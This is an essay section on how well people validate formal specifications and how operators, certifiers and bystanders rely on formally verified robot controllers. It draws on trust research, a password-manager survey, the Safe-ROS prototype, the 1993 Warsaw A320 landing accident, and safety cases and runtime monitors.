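*Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) compared feedback on people's own performance with feedback about the subject they were judging. Performance feedback reduced overconfidence but did not improve discrimination, while feedback about the subject improved discrimination but increased overconfidence. Something similar may have happened to the people familiar with formal methods in 2023.

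Brief online training looks unpromising. In *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, Martin and Mandel (2025) scored people's stated confidence and showed them the results, but calibration did not improve in experiments with 610 and 871 participants. Martin and Mandel note that some methods reduce bias, but these usually involve intensive sessions with an experienced trainer.

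Other results suggest that feedback can improve calibration. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, people underrated themselves by 14.5 points on average at the start and by 6.3 at the end. The group that received feedback on its self-judgements improved modestly more than the other group (p = 0.039). In a visual task, eight sessions of feedback on confidence ratings improved calibration. Interns diagnosing X-rays, whose work is closer to reviewing a specification, also became better calibrated with feedback, but perhaps only because they got better at diagnosis.

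None of these studies used formal specifications. Giving people feedback on their judgments of specifications is harder because, as Lahiri notes, only the user can say whether a specification is correct. A radiologist can check a diagnosis against a biopsy within days, but an engineer who approves specification A may not learn that it is wrong until a robot walks past a guard at step 22.

A team could work around this by slipping specifications with known flaws into its reviewers' ordinary work and telling them afterwards which ones they missed. Reviewers would then get feedback on their own performance and on what flaws look like, two kinds of feedback that Stone and Opel found to have different benefits. Even if the reviewers learned nothing, the team could measure what share of such flaws they catch and use that figure in place of the programmers' 49%.

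## Relying on a formally verified controller

A reviewer's approval matters because other people act on it. After a successful proof, an operator may stop watching the robot, a manager may let visitors into the building, and a visitor may walk across the robot's path. All three rely on the guarantee, probably without having read the formula.

### Trust, reliance and the people who rely

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. Trust can lead to reliance, which is behavior such as leaving a controller switched on or looking away from it. But an operator can trust a controller and still have no time to engage it. Lee and See think trust guides people most when a machine is too complex for them to understand completely, as a verified planner is for nearly everyone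 who depends on it.

Reliance is appropriate when it matches what the machine can do in the circumstances. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call over-reliance *misuse* and the neglect of useful automation *disuse*. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost the potential benefits. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes *automation bias*, a related term, as deferring to a system's output even when contrary evidence is available.

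Suppose somebody has proved that the robot in the guard example satisfies specification B. An operator over-relies on the proof if she sends the robot across a greasy floor with an urgent delivery, because the proof guarantees arrival only if the robot slips at most 16 times. She under-relies on it if she walks beside the robot all day on a dry floor to keep it away from a guard who never moves.

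People who are inclined to trust machines don't necessarily over-rely on them. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while the rest detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

The people who depend on a verified controller differ in what they can check. A developer relies on the proof when she stops testing the part it covers, but she can read the formula it proves. A certifier relies on it when he approves the system for use, but he mostly sees evidence the developer has chosen to show him. An operator knows how the robot has behaved recently but probably not what anyone has proved about it. A bystander usually hasn't chosen to rely on the robot and can avoid doing so only by staying away.

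Managers can also rely on a proof on other people's behalf. Parasuraman and Riley use the word *abuse* for automating a function without due regard for the effects on human performance. An example would be a manager who removes the person watching a robot because the robot is "verified", without asking what else that person was watching for.

### What people hear in the word "verified"

Carreira, Ferreira and Mendes (2025), in *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?*, studied how ordinary users respond to claims that software is formally verified. In their first study, 15 people tried a password manager. Ten had a version with a green icon beside each feature that developers could formally verify, along with a short explanation.

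When asked what the icon meant, five of the ten participants mentioned formal verification, and the other five said something about security, such as that the passwords were safe. Six correctly identified the password generator and the storage as verified features. Three thought the whole program was verified, one of them because the icon had appeared in several places.

Lee and See say that trust has low *functional specificity* when it reflects the whole system rather than its individual parts. For example, a person could trust an entire robot because its planner is verified, even though its camera is not.

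In the main study, 200 people, with an average age of 26, answered an online survey. Carreira and colleagues avoided the term "formal verification", which most people don't know, and described a password manager as "mathematically correct", with features as trustworthy as a mathematical proof. They then asked whether this and six other qualities would make people more willing to use it:

| Quality | Share who agreed |
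|---|---|
| Easy for beginners | 87.0% |
| Mathematically correct | 86.5% |
| Made by a trustworthy and familiar company | 81.5% |
| Free | 78.0% |
| Certified by the "Password Manager Security Group" | 76.5% |
| Has support materials such as tutorials | 73.5% |
| Inexpensive | 69.0% |

The researchers invented the Password Manager Security Group to see whether people would agree to anything that sounded good, and three quarters did. Most differences between individual qualities were not statistically significant. The survey therefore shows that people welcome a claim of mathematical correctness, but not that they value it much more than other reassuring claims. It also measured only what people said they would do.

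When asked for their reasons, 67 people mentioned mathematics, one of them "because mathematics doesn't lie". More than half mentioned security. But work on verifying password managers has concentrated on the password generator, and proving that the generator follows the user's rules on length and digits doesn't make stored passwords harder to steal. Participants cared far more about theft. In the survey, 96% said they would stop using a program that exposed their stored passwords, compared with 54.5% for a program that generated a password against their rules.

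Carreira and colleagues advise developers not to overstate what verification achieves. This is hard to do, as their own survey wording shows. It describes the features as certain, when the certainty applies to the proof.

The team suggests repeating the study with autonomous vehicles, and its figures should not be used in place of results from that experiment. People choose to depend on a password manager and can uninstall it, while pedestrians have no such choice about self-driving cars. Still, the study suggests that operators and bystanders may hear "verified" as a promise about the outcome they care about, regardless of what the formula covers.

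Specialists have read more into "verified" than it strictly means, with some justification. When a proof took years, a researcher's reputation depended on proving something worthwhile, so others could assume that the property was not trivial. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that this assumption no longer holds now that AI writes so many of the proofs, and guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold. A verifier had accepted all of the machine-written Java specifications that Misu and colleagues tested, but only about a third were adequate, which supports Keles's argument.

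Keles suggests replacing "formally verified Y" with "verified X properties of Y" and listing the proof's unverified assumptions in every announcement. Even carefully reviewed projects such as CompCert, a verified compiler, and seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, turned out to have bugs.

### From the model to the machine

Suppose now that the specification is sound and everyone knows which properties it covers. Whether the guarantee applies to a particular robot on a particular day still depends on assumptions. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, separate an *abstract guarantee*, Ĝ, which is about a model, from an *operational guarantee*, G, which is about a real machine in its surroundings. Let m be the model, x the material used to build it (such as training data), w the real system and e its environment. Then

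(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (w, e, m, x ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

where ⊨ means "satisfies" and A stands for the assumptions, as W did in the guard example.

Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance published from 2014 to 2024. They gave the assumptions 637 labels in total, since one assumption could have several. Of these, 53.8% concerned modelling, such as how the mathematics represents the system, and only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception. Safety was the most common guarantee, but perception assumptions were less common for safety guarantees than for guarantees that a plan exists or that a system performs well.

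Assumptions about human behaviour were also rare, partly because Li and colleagues excluded research on how people interact with such systems. Some papers may have included perception in a broader model without mentioning it. Even so, a robot can meet its safety guarantee only if it knows roughly where things are, so readers often have to guess how good the robot's sensors need to be.

One of the surveyed papers shows how to state this precisely. Its safety proof holds as long as no more than k of any m consecutive measurements are missing, and an engineer can test a sensor against that condition. The assumption in the guard example, that the position reading is right, is much vaguer. The margin for error is also small, because the detour passes exactly two moves from the guard. If the robot is one square nearer to him than its software calculates, he catches it.

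### A verified stop function

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) state the limits of their guarantee unusually explicitly in *Safe-ROS*. They built a prototype robot for inspecting nuclear waste stores. Ordinary, unverified navigation software drives it, and a small verified program watches for obstacles. The robot is required to stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm.

The small program contains a single rule. If it believes that an obstacle is too close, it sends a stop command and then records the belief that the robot has stopped. A model checker proved that the program satisfies

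G(too_close → F stopped)

where both terms refer to what the program believes. The model checker cannot handle explicit times, so "immediately" in the requirement became "eventually" in the formula. A robot travelling at one metre per second covers 5 cm in a twentieth of a second, but a stop an hour later would satisfy the formula.

The program also records "stopped" as soon as it sends the stop command, so the formula would hold even if the motors did not respond. The valve indicator at Three Mile Island similarly showed that the valve had been signaled to close, not whether it had closed.

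Benjumea and colleagues say that the guarantee applies mainly to the program's internal decisions and does not account for perception errors, message delays or unreliable motors. They tested some of what the proof leaves out by moving obstacles into the robot's path in the laboratory, and the robot stopped every time it detected one within the threshold. Describing the robot as "verified to stop before obstacles" would claim too much, because the team verified the decision to stop but used tests to check whether the robot then stopped.

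### The landing at Warsaw

An accident in 1993 shows what can happen when a condition in the control logic differs from the fact it stands for. On 14 September, an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and a strong tailwind. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) sets out the "on ground" conditions that the aircraft's systems used:

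- The spoilers, panels on the wings that help to slow the aircraft, would deploy only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed or the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots.
- The thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust to slow the aircraft, would deploy only if both shock absorbers were compressed.

Compressing one shock absorber took a load of at least 6,300 kg. The right landing gear touched the runway 770 metres from its start, and the left touched nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Until then neither condition held, so the spoilers and reversers stayed locked while the aircraft covered 755 metres of a 2,800-metre runway. The wheel brakes, which depended on wheel speed, began to work about four seconds later. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots, hit an embankment and caught fire. Two of the 70 people on board died, a pilot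 and a passenger.

Van Lamsweerde's explanation, in which wheels slide on water without turning, could account for the last four seconds but not the first nine, when the left landing gear had not touched the runway.

If someone had proved that the spoilers never deploy unless the "on ground" condition holds, the theorem would have been true throughout the landing. This safety property protects against spoilers deploying in flight. The crew also needed a liveness property, that the spoilers deploy promptly once the aircraft has landed. That property failed because the software did not count an aircraft rolling along the runway on one landing gear as "landed". We cannot tell from one accident how often such mismatches occur, or how many flights the same condition protected.

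### Does poor validation rule out reliance?

The experiments on human validation suggest an argument against relying on verified controllers at all:

1. A proof shows that a model of the controller meets its specification under certain assumptions.
2. The proof gives people a reason to expect the behaviour they want only if the specification captures their intent and the assumptions hold.
3. Somebody has to judge whether they do.
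4. People judge specifications badly, and their confidence gives little warning of their mistakes.
5. So a proof gives nobody a good reason to rely on the controller.

The first premise describes what verification is. The second is also true, but it is about reasons rather than behaviour. A robot with a bad specification may still behave well. For example, a planner that obeys specification A and minimises arrival time will always choose the safe detour, because that is the quickest plan the specification allows.

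The third premise holds even when a tool compares the specification with a formal statement of the intent, because someone has to validate that statement.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise. The evidence for that premise comes mainly from novices working alone, in a single session, on a game they had just learned. The programmers who reviewed Python assertions were mostly professionals and did little better at catching wrong ones, so inexperience does not fully explain the poor results. But no experiment has measured how many flaws remain after a longer project with expert help, such as the dressing robot's. The evidence supports distrusting a quick approval by one person more strongly than it supports distrusting every approval.

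Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because a proof also removes faults that have nothing to do with the specification's soundness. Suppose that out of 100 controllers, ten would violate their specification and, independently, ten have a specification that misses the intent. Suppose also that testing catches six in ten faults of either kind:

| What the team does | Controllers that violate their specification | Controllers with a bad specification | Controllers with either fault |
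|---|---|---|---|
| Neither proof nor testing | 10 | 10 | 19 |
| Proof only | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Testing only | 4 | 4 | about 8 |
| Both | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The numbers are invented, but they show what is wrong with the conclusion. The proof halves the number of faulty controllers even if the reviewers catch nothing, so ignoring it would be under-reliance. Someone who takes "verified" to mean that no controller is faulty over-relies on it. The worst mistake in the table is to stop testing because there is a proof, which would leave a team with more faulty controllers than a team that only tested.

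### What other checks leave to human judgement

The best reply to the argument is that engineers don't have to rely on a proof alone. They can combine it with independent review, testing, a safety case and monitors that run alongside the controller. These measures reduce how much depends on one person's reading of a formula, but none removes the need for judgement.

Machines that check each other can miss the same flaw, as human reviewers can, so designers need to choose ones that are likely to fail in different ways. In the Safe-ROS prototype, the verified program and the navigation software share a laser scanner and a computer, so a fault in the scanner could cause errors in both. Benjumea and colleagues want to give them separate hardware in a final version.

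Testing compares the machine's behaviour directly with what people want, without a formula in between. If the planner saves energy by making as few moves as possible, one test of specification A exposes the specification's flaw, because the robot waits and then walks past the guard. If the planner minimises arrival time, the same test shows the safe detour every time. If an engineer later switches that planner to saving energy and reruns the proof, the proof succeeds because the new plan also satisfies A, but the guard catches the robot. So somebody has to decide which tests to run and when to repeat them. Recognising a bad run is easier, as novices showed when they judged single traces for Prasad and colleagues.

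Physical tests can also reveal faults that simulation misses. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a project on a robotic arm for capturing space debris. The team wrote 20 requirements, proved some properties before running the system and used monitors to check others while it ran. The monitors detected faults the team had deliberately introduced, and physical trials showed that requirements which looked satisfactory in simulation conflicted with the hardware's limits.

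A **safety case** is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It shows which claim the proof supports and which claims need other evidence. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, built software that automatically updates part of such an argument when a formal specification or its verification result changes. They note that engineers otherwise do most of this maintenance by hand, which is costly and error-prone.

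Automatic updating keeps the argument consistent with the specification, but it can't show that the specification is right. Shortening the guard window in specification B from 30 steps to 20 gives specification A. The controller still passes verification, and the software could produce a new argument in which nothing looks wrong. A reviewer would have to ask why the number changed.

**Runtime monitors** can check some of the assumptions while the robot is working. In the framework that Abeywickrama and colleagues propose, a monitor that detects a broken assumption marks the corresponding claim in the safety case as "reopened". The team has built only the design stage so far, using an illustrative inspection robot, so there is no evidence yet of how this works in use. For the guard example, monitors might do the following:

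| What reliance on the robot assumes | What a monitor could do | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|
| The guard stays where he is | check by camera that he is in his square | whether anyone else could catch the robot |
| The position reading is right | compare two independent readings | how large a difference is dangerous |
| At most 16 steps slip | count the slips | what the robot should do if it is going to be late |
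| Specification B captures what the owners want | nothing | the whole judgement |

Monitors could help operators adjust their trust as the machine's capability changes from moment to moment, which Lee and See call *temporal specificity*. For example, a monitor that counts slips can show a change when the floor gets wet, while the verification certificate stays the same.

False alarms could undo this benefit. Suppose the guard leaves his post on one mission in 1,000, and the monitor notices 99% of the time but also raises a false alarm on 1% of the other missions. In 1,000 missions it will raise about 11 alarms, only one of them real, and an operator who has dismissed ten false alarms may dismiss the real one too. Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse and say designers often neglect how rare the condition is when they set the alarm's sensitivity.

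Someone also has to decide what happens after a genuine alarm. Benjumea and colleagues point out that stopping doesn't always make a robot safe, because it may stop beside a hazard. The inspection robot in Abeywickrama and colleagues' example slows down when radiation passes one threshold and halts to await recovery when it passes a higher one. In both states it ignores the operator's commands, to prevent unsafe overrides. This protects the robot from an operator who relies too little on its controller, but it also means the engineers who chose the thresholds have made the operator's decision in advance.

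### What a certifier has to accept

Certification adds a person whose job is to question the developer's evidence. In the UK nuclear industry, according to Benjumea and colleagues, site licensees or regulators would have to accept the verification tools before anyone used the robot in practice, so a reviewer has to judge the tools as well as the results. The team adds that a complete safety argument would also have to define which states are safe, how the robot recovers from a fault and which faults it can tolerate, and the formula about obstacles covers none of these.

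Salehi Fathabadi warns in *Formal Verification for Human-Centred Trust in AI* that technical correctness without human understanding risks becoming "certification theater". This is a position paper, not a study of certifiers, but the evidence on users gives some reason to take the warning seriously. Lee and See observe that people trust engineers because of the profession's education and regulation rather than any assessment of the individual engineer. Operators and bystanders probably trust certified machines in much the same way. That works well if the certifier has compared the specification with the conditions in which the robot will run. If the certifier has only confirmed that a proof exists, they cannot easily tell, and most people in the password survey were prepared to trust a certifier that did not exist.
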